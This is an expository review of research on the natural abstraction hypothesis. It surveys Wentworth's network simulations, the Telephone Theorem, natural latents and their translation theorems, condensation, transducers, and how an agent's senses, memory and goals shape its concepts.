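The theorems leave the size open, but Wentworth measured it in 2021 in a simulated network of 50,000 variables. He scattered points on a plane, linked neighbouring points, and made each variable a weighted sum of the variables feeding into it plus Gaussian noise. He then picked small regions far apart and asked how many numbers from one region were needed to predict another.

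In a linear system like this, a singular value decomposition of the covariances between two regions splits their relationship into separate channels and gives the strength of each. Two regions of 109 and 129 variables shared at most seven channels and probably three, since the weaker ones were hard to tell from rounding error. Across his runs and ways of counting, the number was usually between three and ten. He also compared the first region with a third, and the two strongest channels used almost the same summaries of the first region as in the first comparison, with correlations of about 0.996. This bears directly on the worry about many routes, because the same few numbers were useful in two different places.

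The boundary of a region always screens off the inside from the outside, so Wentworth checked whether he had merely rediscovered it. It seems he had not, because the number of channels stayed flat as he enlarged the region and its boundary grew. He had also set the random weights at what he thought was the hardest point. With weaker connections, noise erased everything, and with stronger ones, a single pattern dominated the whole network. When he replaced the plane with a random graph, in which any two variables are only a few links apart, the summaries grew to ten or twelve numbers and agreed less reliably between regions. This is some evidence that locality is responsible for the small summaries, as the argument requires. But he built locality and noise into the network himself, and it had no chaos.

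Wentworth had planned to extend the method to chaotic systems by treating them as approximately linear over small regions, but he gave up on this within six months. A chaotic system typically moves far from its starting state and later returns arbitrarily close to it. A linear approximation near the start can show how fast neighbouring paths separate there, but what information survives depends on the whole path out and back. He and a collaborator, Jeffery Andrade, also tried to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, but this basically did not work.

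A reader had the same difficulty with a more physical test. Wentworth had suggested simulating realistic objects, calculating how each final position and velocity responds to a tiny change in each initial one, and applying a singular value decomposition to the table of results. He predicted that the strongest channels would correspond roughly to whole objects. The reader simulated hundreds of particles for more than a thousand steps, but the singular values exploded, even for an arrangement that looked quite stable. The reader hadn't yet ruled out a programming error, but the reader and Wentworth both suspected chaos in the small movements of the particles. If they were right, the result counts against the method more than the claim. The large-scale arrangement stayed predictable while the particles did not, as the environment claim would lead us to expect, but the calculation couldn't separate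 the two.

Wentworth (2023), in *A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system*, returned to a case without chaos. He placed 500 particles at random in a cube and calculated their gravitational potential at 450 points in a second cube, two side-lengths away in each of the three directions. The particles have 1,500 coordinates, but if the second cube were extremely far away, the three coordinates of their centre of mass would be enough to calculate the potential there. At this moderate distance, the singular values fell in steps. A handful of components gave a relative precision of about 14%, and after some 120 components only the computer's rounding error remained.

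The size of the summary therefore depends on how much precision is needed. For the same two cubes, "a handful" and "120" are both correct, and both are much smaller than 1,500. Some stopping points also seem better than others, since adding a few more components in the middle of a step gains almost nothing. But gravity smooths out fine detail with distance even without noise, so this mechanism differs from the one in a gas. Wentworth noted that chaos would defeat the test and is probably responsible for much of the simplicity he wants to explain.

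### Related evidence from physics

Physicists have studied a similar kind of compression in physical models. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra, Transtrum and Sethna, 2013) examines which of a model's parameters an observer could work out from measurements at different scales. In one model, a particle hops along a line, with a separate probability for each length of hop. An observer who watches single hops can estimate all these probabilities, but one who sees only where many particles end up after a long time sees a bell curve. The curve's centre and width depend only on the average hop and the spread of the hops, so other differences between the probabilities have almost no visible effect. A model of a magnet showed a similar pattern.

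This helps explain how simple large-scale laws can hold for materials whose small-scale workings differ. But the compressed quantities are parameters of the laws, while the environment claim is about the state of a particular system. A fluid can obey an equation with only two constants even when describing its currents takes millions of numbers. The result makes the environment claim more plausible but doesn't test it.

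In *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*, Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2024) examined whether a few patterns can approximate the table of connections in a real complex network. One of their networks, a map of much of a fruit fly's brain, has 21,733 nodes, and the singular values of its connection table fall off rapidly. If k patterns could rebuild such a table exactly, and each node responded to a weighted sum of its inputs, the nodes would affect one another only through k combined signals. Real tables only come close to this, and small leftover terms can matter in a system that amplifies them. Still, nobody designed these networks to have simple summaries, so the finding usefully adds to Wentworth's simulations.

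### Useful abstractions at finite distances

The Telephone Theorem describes what information remains in the limit of infinite distance, but people use abstractions at ordinary distances. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that a gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but not to anyone in another galaxy, because noise has erased the information by then. The same problem arises over time, since no gear's speed will make any difference at the heat death of the universe. If natural abstractions included only what survives in the limit, neither "gear speed" nor "tree" would qualify.

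Wentworth fully agreed with this objection, and later said that finite systems had turned out harder than he expected. He described a version of the theorem that does not need an infinite chain. Take n variables that carry information about some target, and keep removing whichever one's removal loses the most information. The total loss can't exceed the target's entropy H, so at some stage removing any one of the remaining variables loses at most H/n. If the target's entropy is 10 bits and there are 1,000 variables, that is at most 0.01 bits. The hope is that interesting abstractions are found at such stages. However, such a stage might come only after all the information has gone, so this version has the same weakness as the original.

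The finite case needs a wide gap between the scale at which most detail disappears and the scale at which the useful summary does, and gases have such a gap. A molecule in ordinary air loses its original direction within about a billionth of a second, while a warm patch one centimetre across takes several seconds to fade by conduction, and a patch one metre across would take hours if the air stayed still. Anyone making predictions over a tenth of a second can therefore ignore the molecules but should keep track of the warm patches. In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), Wentworth looked for a better foundation than the Telephone Theorem, which had been his main one for about a year and a half.

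Other systems have no such gap. Turbulent air contains eddies of every size from kilometres down to millimetres, and each size lasts a little longer than the next one down. A forecaster can include eddies down to whatever size the computer can handle, and no cut-off is much better than a slightly larger or smaller one. The environment claim may still hold here, since every cut-off discards the molecules, but there would be a continuous range of possible summaries and no obvious reason for two forecasters to choose the same one.

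### Whether the summary depends on the observer

Critics raise a deeper objection to the gas example, that energy and volume are natural summaries only relative to a choice the observer has made. In classical mechanics, the exact state of an isolated gas at one moment determines its exact state at every other moment, earlier or later, so no information disappears, just as in the chain that copies a million bits. Information disappears only when an observer groups nearby states together and ignores the differences within each group, which physicists call coarse-graining. The laws of motion don't specify how to group the states, so the observer has to choose.

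This is right about exact snapshots, but for a gas the choice makes little difference. If each collision multiplies errors by 100, an observer whose instruments are a million times more precise can follow the molecules for only three more collisions. After a thousandth of a second, a person with a thermometer and a machine with far better sensors would make essentially the same forecast, based on the conserved quantities. Only an observer with nearly perfect knowledge and enormous computing power could do better. Real boxes also exchange heat and radiation with their surroundings, which spreads the missing information beyond what an observer could measure.

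Observers can differ in what they can do to a system, as well as in how precisely they measure it, and whether information counts as lost can depend on what they can do. In 1950 the physicist Erwin Hahn reported that the magnetic signal from atomic nuclei in a sample could fade as the nuclei fell out of step, then reappear after another radio pulse brought them back into step. An observer who couldn't apply that pulse would have concluded that the information was gone. Such reversals are hard to arrange, however, and Hahn's nuclei were not chaotic in the way that gas molecules are.

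How much information distant parts of the world share also depends on which variables we treat as the parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine two particles that are always on the same side of a line, so the position of either one reveals something about the other. A physicist could equally well describe the pair by their centre of mass and the distance between them, which may share no information.

Wentworth answers that physics already supplies them. Because influences travel through space from neighbour to neighbour, it makes sense to divide the world into local patches, and no sensible observer would use variables that blend five widely separated patches. How someone describes the inside of each patch doesn't affect the information it shares with others. One of the three replied that physicists routinely use the centre of mass, which blends distant particles. It is also hard to allow only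 local changes of description, because a long series of them, each overlapping the last, can add up to a change that mixes the whole system.

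## When one agent's concepts must translate into another's

According to the redundancy claim, natural abstractions are functions of information repeated in many parts of a system. This claim has led to theorems about when one agent's concepts must be translatable into another's. The central theorem has a short, undisputed proof, but there are doubts about how often its conditions hold and how useful this kind of translation is.

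### Two earlier definitions

Wentworth first defined redundant information by repeated resampling. The procedure starts with variables X₁ to Xₙ, such as the states of n patches of a gear. It repeatedly picks a patch at random, discards its state, and draws a new one from its distribution given the states of the other patches. A detail found in only one patch disappears when that patch is resampled, but the speed of rotation survives because it can be recovered from the other patches. The redundant information is whatever the final states still reveal about the original ones. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling, and they usually want its states to stop depending on the starting point quickly. *Natural Abstractions* notes that redundancy slows this down.

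The definition is too generous because information repeated in only two patches survives resampling, whereas a natural abstraction should be available in many. Chan, Lang and Jenner therefore suggest resampling several patches at a time. The definition is also too strict, because with any noise at all, nothing may survive in the limit. Suppose someone draws one of the two biased coins from the bag described earlier, flips it 100 times and gets 90 heads. Resampling one flip at a time will keep the number of heads near 90 for an extremely long time, but eventually a run of unlikely draws will shift the flips to mostly tails. In the limit, the flips carry no information about which coin was drawn.

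Wentworth's second definition uses the minimal latent, which is the smallest variable that makes all the patches independent of one another once its value is known. "Smallest" means that any other variable with this property contains all the information the minimal latent has about the patches. The two definitions are connected. If someone knows every patch except the third, only the third is uncertain, so it has no other uncertain patch to depend on. Knowing the other patches therefore makes all the patches independent, so together they must contain everything in the minimal latent. The same holds whichever patch is left out, so the minimal latent survives when any one of them is resampled. Chan, Lang and Jenner consider this an informal argument that still needs a proper proof.

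### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell start from two agents instead. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observed variables, X₁ and X₂, which might be two distant regions of a gas. Alice's model explains them with a latent variable Λᴬ and Bob's with a latent variable Λᴮ. The agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about other things. Each agent's latent also fully explains why the two observed variables depend on each other:

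P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

A latent that satisfies this equation is a mediator. Alice doesn't know which mediator Bob uses, so she wants her latent Λᴬ to be a function of his latent Λᴮ, whichever mediator that is. Anyone who knew the value of Λᴮ could then work out the value of Λᴬ.

She can have this guarantee if her latent is also redundant, meaning that X₁ alone determines it and so does X₂ alone:

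H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

A bicycle's colour is roughly redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, because any patch shows it. A latent that is both a mediator and redundant is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable region reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated regions are independent.

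The guarantee follows from a theorem that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redundant latent. Then Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given Λ, the variables X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ. This is possible only if Λ leaves no uncertainty about Λ′, which means Λ determines Λ′. Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption and Alice's is redundant, so his determines hers.

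A natural latent is therefore also the smallest possible mediator and the largest possible redundant latent. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same two variables, each latent determines the other, just as a temperature in Celsius determines the temperature in kelvins.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no other kind of latent gives Alice her guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁. By the same reasoning, it must also be a function of X₂, so it is redundant.

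This half of the result depends on allowing Bob some very odd choices, such as storing a complete copy of half his data as his explanation of the other half. Few minds would do this, and if Bob had to use something more compact, weaker conditions might be enough to give Alice her guarantee. A concept that fails the redundancy condition may therefore still translate well in practice.

The other half is limited too, because Bob's latent may contain much more than Alice's, and the theorem doesn't imply that anything in his mind corresponds to her concept. If his latent is the complete state of one region of the gas, it determines the temperature, but Bob may never have calculated it. Wentworth and Lorell still expect many systems to use natural latents. A system that has to pass its information through a narrow channel should favour the smallest mediator, and one that must cope when any single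 input is unreliable should track what all its inputs have in common. The convergence claim would need this step, which they offer as intuition.

### How much repetition is enough

Exact natural latents are rare, so it matters that the theorem tolerates errors. The error in mediation is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information that the two observed variables still share when Λ is known. The errors in redundancy are H(Λ′ | X₁) and H(Λ′ | X₂). The approximate theorem is

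H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams, while *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter algebraic proof. Intuitively, if Bob knows Λ and then learns X₁, his remaining uncertainty about Λ′ is at most H(Λ′ | X₁). What he learned about Λ′ from X₁ is at most what he learned about X₂ from it, plus whatever part of Λ′ isn't determined by X₂, and these are the other two terms.

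In their worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. She considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The first batch's majority is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same majority. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first batch's majority is 0.058 bits. Nearly all of it comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which make up 6% of the possibilities. Wentworth and Lorell allow 0.058 bits for each of the two redundancy errors and conclude that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own majority exactly, so one of those errors is zero and the bound can be cut to 0.058 bits.

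Carol's majority isn't a natural latent, because it is a poor mediator. Someone who knew only that most flips in the first batch were heads would still learn a lot about the second batch from hearing that the first had 900 heads and 100 tails.

The bag of two coins shows more directly how much repetition a natural latent needs. A hidden fair bit represents which coin was drawn, and each flip copies that bit with error probability 0.1. X₁ and X₂ each consist of k flips. The coin is an exact mediator between them, so only the redundancy condition remains to be checked.

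| Flips in each observed variable | Uncertainty about the coin after seeing one variable | Most uncertainty Bob's latent can leave about the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 3 | 0.14 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 5 | 0.04 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 7 | 0.01 bits | 0.03 bits |

The coin has only one bit of entropy, so a bound of 0.94 bits guarantees almost nothing. With seven flips on each side, Bob's latent has to identify the coin nearly perfectly. Physical examples work so well because even a visible patch of a gear contains so many atoms that their average motion gives the speed of rotation very precisely. A concept is much less likely to qualify when the evidence for it consists of a few weak pieces, as with a stranger's motive for a single remark.

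How the evidence is grouped also matters, because the proven bound on the error grows with the number of observed variables. For 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one variable and the last 500 as the other.

### Common information

In the 1970s, information theorists began trying to define what two variables have in common. Peter Gács and János Körner proposed in 1973 to measure it by the largest entropy of any quantity that can be calculated exactly from either variable alone. In the terms used here, this is the entropy of the largest redundant latent. In 1975, Aaron Wyner proposed using the least information about the pair that a mediator can contain. The mutual information between the two variables is at least Gács and Körner's measure and at most Wyner's.

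If Λ is a natural latent, meaning it is both redundant and a mediator, its entropy equals the mutual information of X₁ and X₂, and all three measures agree. Conversely, if Gács and Körner's measure equals the mutual information, then the largest redundant latent accounts for everything the variables share, so it is a natural latent. This restates Wentworth and Lorell's condition for an exact natural latent to exist, which is that some quantity must have exactly the same value whether computed from X₁ or X₂, and the two variables must be independent given that value.

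Two single flips of the coin from the bag are far from this. Gács and Körner's measure is zero, because each flip can come out either way whatever the other's result, so the only quantity that can be computed from either one alone is a constant. The mutual information is 0.32 bits. Wyner's measure is 0.74 bits, achieved with the coin as the mediator. With three flips on each side, the mutual information rises to 0.75 bits and Wyner's measure is at most 0.98 bits, but Gács and Körner's is still zero, and would be even with a million flips. A little noise is enough to destroy exact agreement, so the approximate version of the theorem is the one that matters for the real world. Whether a good approximate natural latent exists has to be checked case by case.

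*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a way to look for a natural latent without guessing it in advance. The method resamples every variable once, each conditional on the original values of the others, and treats the new values as the latent. This latent is competitive with the best approximate natural latent available, so if it is poor, that is evidence that no good one exists.

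### What the two agents must already agree on

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Real minds never agree perfectly, and *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that even a tiny disagreement can cause a large mismatch between their latents. It constructs two distributions that are very close by KL divergence in both directions. Each has a very precise natural latent, but one latent contains information that the other lacks entirely. The mismatch can be exponentially large compared with the disagreement. The post suggests that part of the problem is KL divergence, because a small divergence doesn't mean that two distributions are alike in every way that matters. Requiring agreement by a stricter measure might make the theorem robust to small disagreements, but that requirement would be harder for two real minds to meet.

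The two agents must also divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. In a version of the two-particle example from *Natural Abstractions*, a fair coin sets the target for both particles at either +3 or −3, and each particle misses it by an independent, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1. The side the coin picks is an almost perfect natural latent over the two positions, because the positions are independent given the side, and either one reveals the side with less than a hundredth of a bit of uncertainty. The same system can be described by its centre of mass and the difference between the positions. These two numbers are independent, since the difference depends only on the two misses and, because the misses are normally distributed with equal spread, is unrelated to their average. This description makes the same predictions, but its two variables share no information,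 so the only natural latent over them is a constant.

Chan, Lang and Jenner mention simpler ways to change the amount of redundancy, such as listing a variable twice or merging several into one. If a thermometer's reading appears twice in the data, even its random error becomes redundant information. Wentworth replies that we can use physical locality to decide how to divide the world. This helps with gears and gases, but less with concepts like "debt" or "grammar", where it isn't clear what the local patches would be.

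### Latents with randomness in them

Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 definition requires each observed variable to determine the latent. An earlier, looser version required only that neither variable add information about the latent once the other is known, so that I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) and I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) are both zero. They call latents that meet the looser definition stochastic and those that meet the 2025 definition deterministic.

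The looser version is a problem because it lets a latent contain private noise. Suppose Alice's latent is the temperature of a gas and the result of a coin she flipped at home. The flip is independent of the gas, so the looser condition still holds, but no latent of Bob's could determine its result. Wentworth and Lorell recall that this approach put an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything in their first paper on the subject. They kept it for a while because they worried that deterministic latents might be too rare to be useful.

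They therefore conjectured that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one with comparable errors also exists, and they offered a reward for a proof. An example in *$500 bounty problem* makes this plausible. The latent's first bit is useful and its later bits are largely random, so keeping only the first bit gives a deterministic latent that is almost as good. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* searched numerically for counterexamples among pairs of variables with three values each. In the worst cases it could confirm, the best deterministic latent had about 1.79 times the error of the best stochastic one. The search became unreliable for larger variables because the optimiser kept getting stuck.

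After four months of work, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They withdrew the result because one step was invalid and they couldn't repair it. The translation theorems were not affected, because they use the deterministic definition from the start. But without the proof, Wentworth and Lorell could no longer be sure that this definition covers everything the looser stochastic one does. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* restored that assurance with a new proof a year later, in August 2026.

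The new result concerns the total error. A comment on the August post explains why it can't be strengthened to guarantee a deterministic latent that mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and has comparable redundancy errors. Suppose the two variables are single flips of the coin from the bag, and a stochastic latent reveals the first flip 1% of the time and otherwise reveals nothing. Its mediation error is 0.317 bits, slightly below the 0.320 bits of a constant latent, and its redundancy error is only 0.007 bits. A deterministic latent can't make such a small improvement on the constant. For these two flips, any deterministic latent that mediates better than the constant has a redundancy error of at least 0.68 bits, about a hundred times as large. The example doesn't contradict the result for total error, because the constant's total of 0.320 bits is already lower than the stochastic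 latent's.

The new proof doesn't make good natural latents any more common. One batch of 1,000 flips of Carol's coin gives about 4.4 bits about its bias, and a second batch raises this to about 4.9. That extra half bit is a redundancy error. Larger batches won't shrink it, since doubling the data always narrows the estimate by about the same factor. The estimates from Carol's two batches can therefore match in the first few digits of the bias, but there will always be a next digit on which they only partly agree.

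### Translations that nobody can carry out

In the theorem, "translatable" means only that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, and that function may be impractical to compute. For example, let π be a one-way permutation, a practically irreversible scrambling described by Chan, Lang and Jenner. If Alice's latent is Λ and Bob's is π(Λ), then both are natural latents whenever one is, but Alice can't in practice recover hers from his.

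This is a serious gap in the theorem, though the extreme case is unlikely to arise in a working mind. Bob presumably keeps his latent in order to predict X₂ from X₁. If he has stored π(Λ), he generally has to unscramble it before he can use it to predict anything about X₂, and he is no better at unscrambling it than Alice. A mind with limited computing power therefore has a reason to store what it knows in a form that is easy to use. A form that is easy for Bob to use could still be awkward for anyone else, such as one spread over thousands of components that only the rest of his own machinery can read. Chan, Lang and Jenner think that a complete theory will have to describe how minds represent abstractions as well as what information they contain. They mention an existing version of information theory that accounts for computing limits as a possible starting point.

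A second gap, which affects the discreteness claim, is that the theorem gives no reason to divide shared information in one way rather than another. The natural latent over the patches of a gear is everything the patches have in common, including the rotation speed ω and the temperature T. A mind that stores ω + T and ω − T has the same information as one that stores ω and T, so their latents are equivalent under the theorem.

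### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, considers ways to divide the description of a set of given variables among many latents. Each latent has a label that lists the given variables it helps to determine. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. When a visitor asks about several subjects at once, the clerk must fetch every notebook whose label mentions any of them. A good system keeps the number of notebooks fetched as small as possible for every combination of questions.

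Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives a small example. A fair coin selects a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen from two in that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". If each word is stored separately, at two bits each, a question about the first two words takes four bits. Those words contain only three bits between them, but the topic is stored twice. Storing the topic once, with a label that lists all three words, and adding one bit for each word removes this duplication. Every question then takes exactly as many bits as its answer contains. If the topic's label lists only the second and third words, the first word needs its own copy of the topic, and some questions again take more bits than their answers contain.

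More formally, the score for a set of given variables is the total entropy of all the latents whose labels overlap that set. Each latent's entropy is conditional on the latents with larger labels that include its own. The score can't fall below the joint entropy of the given variables in the set, and a description that reaches this minimum for every set is a perfect condensation. According to Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, a perfect condensation requires that any one of the given variables on a latent's label be enough to determine that latent, as any one word reveals the topic. This is the redundancy condition, applied separately to each latent. The latents must also satisfy independence conditions that correspond to mediation.

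Eisenstat's main theorem is that any two perfect condensations of the same variables must correspond. For any set of the given variables, consider the latents in each condensation whose labels are that set or a larger set containing it. Each condensation's collection of these latents determines the other's. In the approximate version, one condensation's latents can nearly be recovered from a somewhat larger collection in the other, with an error that depends on how far the two condensations are from perfect. The theorem applies to any agents that describe the same given variables efficiently in this sense, whatever their goals or design.

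Gillen and Chiang prove that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case. Any natural latent can serve as the top latent of a simple condensation. Conversely, an approximate condensation yields a weaker kind of natural latent for any subset of the given variables, one that can be recovered from all but one of them. The latent is the full kind when the subset has no further structure.

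Condensation separates concepts about different parts of the world, but does little to separate different properties of the same part. In the gear example, rotation ω and temperature T both affect every patch, so they have the same label and condensation merges them into one latent. If the given variables also include a stationary piece of metal touching the gear at the same temperature, T has a larger label than ω, and any two perfect condensations must agree on T. They need not agree on ω alone, because one could use ω + T instead, from which anyone who knows T can recover ω.

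Perfect condensation is often impossible, and sometimes it can't even be approximated well. Demski traces this to cases where variables share information that has no sensible place to be stored. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits and X₃ shows whether they differ. Any two of these determine the third, so all three contain two bits in total. A perfect condensation would need a one-bit latent labelled with each pair, making three bits. To bring the total back to two, it would also need a latent labelled with all three variables and containing minus one bit of entropy, which is impossible.

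In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat describes stronger conditions under which the latents of two descriptions should match one for one. The latents must be recoverable from modest samples of the given variables, and different latents must affect clearly different sets of variables. One of his examples has many biased dice, each contributing to many observations. He would like less artificial examples.

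His example of a random walk seems to count against the discreteness claim. A walker takes a long series of steps, each forwards or backwards with equal probability. One person summarises the path by the walker's position halfway through, then at the middle of each half, and so on. Another person cuts the path at slightly different places. Both descriptions satisfy the independence condition exactly, and neither seems better than the other. Each position in one can be estimated fairly well from a few positions in the other, but the positions don't match one to one. A magnet near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism, with islands of every size inside larger islands, raises the same difficulty. In such systems, good descriptions seem to form a continuum.

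Condensation has two of the same gaps as the theory of natural latents. It ignores how much computation it takes to get an answer from the notebooks after they are retrieved, so one-way permutations are a problem here too. It also requires both agents to start from the same given variables, and Demski acknowledges that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. Kirchner calculated a version of the score for features found in small language models, but did not test whether two descriptions with good scores agree.

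### Transducers

Natural latents and condensation both describe a fixed set of variables. An agent that acts in the world also needs a model of how the world responds to its actions over time. One such model is a transducer, a machine with hidden states. At each step it receives an action, then produces an output and moves to a new state according to fixed probabilities. Its interface is the probability of every output sequence given every action sequence. Two agents that make the same predictions have transducers with the same interface, but the hidden states may be quite different.

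*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, by Santiago Cifuentes, examines when such transducers must have a common structure. It compares them by merging states. In one example, a two-state machine alternates between 0 and 1 while the user chooses "continue", and holds its place when the user chooses "stay". A redundant version cycles through four states, and merging the opposite states gives the two-state machine without changing any of the probabilities. If every transducer with a given interface could be merged into the same smallest one, all agents with those predictions would share that structure.

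This is false for transducers in general. Earlier work had found interfaces with no common smallest machine, and Cifuentes proves that allowing errors doesn't help. He measures the error of a merger by the largest difference it makes to the probability of any one-step event, so it runs from 0 to 1. For one quite simple interface, there is no transducer into which all the others can be merged with an error below 1. An error of 1 permits any merger, so this is the strongest failure his measure allows. Agreement on predictions therefore isn't enough, as Quine's argument would suggest, and we need further restrictions on the agents.

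One approach is to consider only predictive transducers, whose states contain no information about the future beyond what is in the visible history. The model with a hidden coin in a bag is not predictive, because someone who knew which coin it was could forecast the next flip better than someone who had seen only the earlier flips. A predictive model of the same flips tracks how many more heads than tails have come up, which is all that the history reveals about the next flip. For predictive transducers, a common smallest machine always exists, and its states are groups of histories that lead to exactly the same forecasts.

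But the result is fragile in much the same way as natural latents are. Cifuentes gives a series of interfaces whose predictions differ from a target's by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, yet any merger of an interface's smallest machine with the target's has an error of at least 1/2. Two interfaces may behave completely differently after a rare history, and the smallest machine must include a state for that history however rare it is. He restores the result with a stricter measure of agreement, which compares forecasts after every possible history and weights rare and common ones equally. Two agents then share the structure if they differ by less than half the smallest gap between any two of the target's states. In one example with three states, the gap is 1/6, so the agents must differ by less than 1/12. An agent that learns from data will have seen few examples of the rarest histories, so it is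 hard to see how two such agents would agree this closely.

The other restriction gives a result that is easier to apply to neural networks. In a linear transducer, the state is a list of numbers, which need not be probabilities, and each step multiplies it by a matrix. The smallest such transducer can be found from a table with a row for each possible past and a column for each possible future, where each entry is the probability of that past followed by that future. The number of linearly independent rows is the number of dimensions required. If that number is finite, a slight change in the predictions changes the table only slightly, and Cifuentes proves that the smallest transducers of all sufficiently similar interfaces can be mapped to a common one, with an error proportional to the disagreement. The constant of proportionality depends on the interface and may be large. The theorem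 covers agents whose models are already as small as possible. For models with unused or duplicated parts, he found no uniform limit on the error.

Neural networks store intermediate results as lists of numbers, so Cifuentes suspects that linear transducers suit them better than predictive ones, although no experiment has yet found a linear transducer inside a network. If he is right, a single matrix should be able to translate between the states of networks that make similar predictions. This would partly answer the objection about one-way permutations, because multiplying by a matrix is easy. It would not help with discreteness, because the smallest linear transducers with the same interface match only up to an invertible change of coordinates. One network could store ω and T while another stored two mixtures of them, and the two would be equivalent under the theorem.

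## How goals, senses and limits shape the abstractions a mind uses

The translation theorems apply to agents that already make the same predictions about the same variables. Whether real minds meet this condition depends on what they can sense, how much they can store and what they want. The convergence claim is therefore about cognition, and it has to specify which minds it covers and under what conditions. *Abstractions are not Natural*, the post behind the 2024 dispute over what the hypothesis means, examines this question by changing one thing about a mind at a time.

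People mostly agree that a mind's surroundings affect which abstractions it uses. A Sentinel Islander, whose people live in isolation, probably has no concept of a laptop because he has never encountered one. If he moved to a city, worked on a laptop for ten hours a day and still had no concept of one, that would be evidence that "laptop" isn't a natural abstraction.

### Different senses

Suppose two systems explore the same world with the same goals, using cameras that are identical except that one records in colour and the other in black and white. Only the system with the colour camera forms a concept of blue. The post's author expects defenders of the hypothesis to blame the camera, but suspects that for any abstraction, someone could design a sensor that would prevent a system from forming it.

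Wentworth replies that sufficiently capable minds get around the limits of their senses, as people did with infrared light. A system with a black-and-white camera could hold a blue filter over the lens and notice that some objects darken more than others. Another commenter pointed to Tadoma, a method by which deafblind people follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face. They learn the same concepts as everyone else through a different sense. But they have human brains and teachers who already know the concepts, so Tadoma doesn't show that a mind would find them on its own.

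The reply predicts that the two systems' concepts will differ at first and become more alike as they become more capable. A highly capable system that had filters and a use for colour, but never formed the concept, would be evidence against this prediction. But blue may be a poor test case. A system with a prism would discover wavelength, which varies continuously, and where people divide blue from green depends partly on the receptors in human eyes.

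An earlier post, "Natural abstractions are observer-dependent", covers similar ground to *Abstractions are not Natural*. The earlier post records a conversation in which another researcher suggested to Wentworth that pressure is a useful concept only because people care about large-scale patterns, and that somebody who cared about the exact position of one gas particle would have no use for it. Wentworth answered that, because of chaos, pressure, temperature and volume are still nearly all that such a person could use to forecast where the particle will be much later. If they cared only about a very fine detail of its position, no feasible measurement would improve on a guess, and they would need no abstraction.

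The other researcher then concluded that which summaries count as natural depends on what an observer can distinguish, and possibly on the observer's goals too. Wentworth agreed. This concession barely weakens his position for a gas, because far better instruments hardly improve the forecast. It weakens his position more where fine detail lasts. For example, someone who can sequence a tree's DNA can use facts that someone who can only look at the tree can't see, and those facts remain useful for generations.

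### Limited memory and the cost argument

To examine limits and goals, the post describes a game played on a six-by-six board of black and white squares. An agent sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time, and can flip the colour of the square under the cursor. After a million steps, it scores one point for every black square in the top half and one for every white square in the bottom half. The board then resets to a random pattern.

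A program can play perfectly with a lookup table of 72 rules, which list what to do on each square when it is white and when it is black. A shorter program needs only four rules. In the top half, it flips white squares and leaves black ones, and in the bottom half it does the opposite. Only the short program contains the categories "top half" and "bottom half". If training penalises long programs in one system and not in another, the two may play identically but use different abstractions. The post makes a similar point about physical limits with the example of a tarantula, which would not form a good concept of Bulgaria however much it was exposed to the country.

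Wentworth responds to cases like these by arguing that reasoning has to use natural abstractions to be both correct and efficient. The lookup table gives correct answers but takes a lot of computing resources. Abstractions that don't fit the world take fewer, but they give wrong answers.

The game supports part of this. On a board of a thousand by a thousand squares, the lookup table would need two million rules, while the short program would still need four. We should therefore expect lookup tables to disappear as tasks grow relative to memory. Researchers could test this by training networks of a fixed size on larger and larger boards. The prediction is only that agents will use some abstraction, though, and convergence also requires them to choose the same one.

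### Different goals

The post's second agent is identical to the first except for its scoring rule. It gets a point for each white square on the outer rim and each black square in the inner four-by-four block. It too can play perfectly with four rules, but its categories are "rim" and "middle". Each agent's categories let it reason correctly with little computation but are of no use to the other agent.

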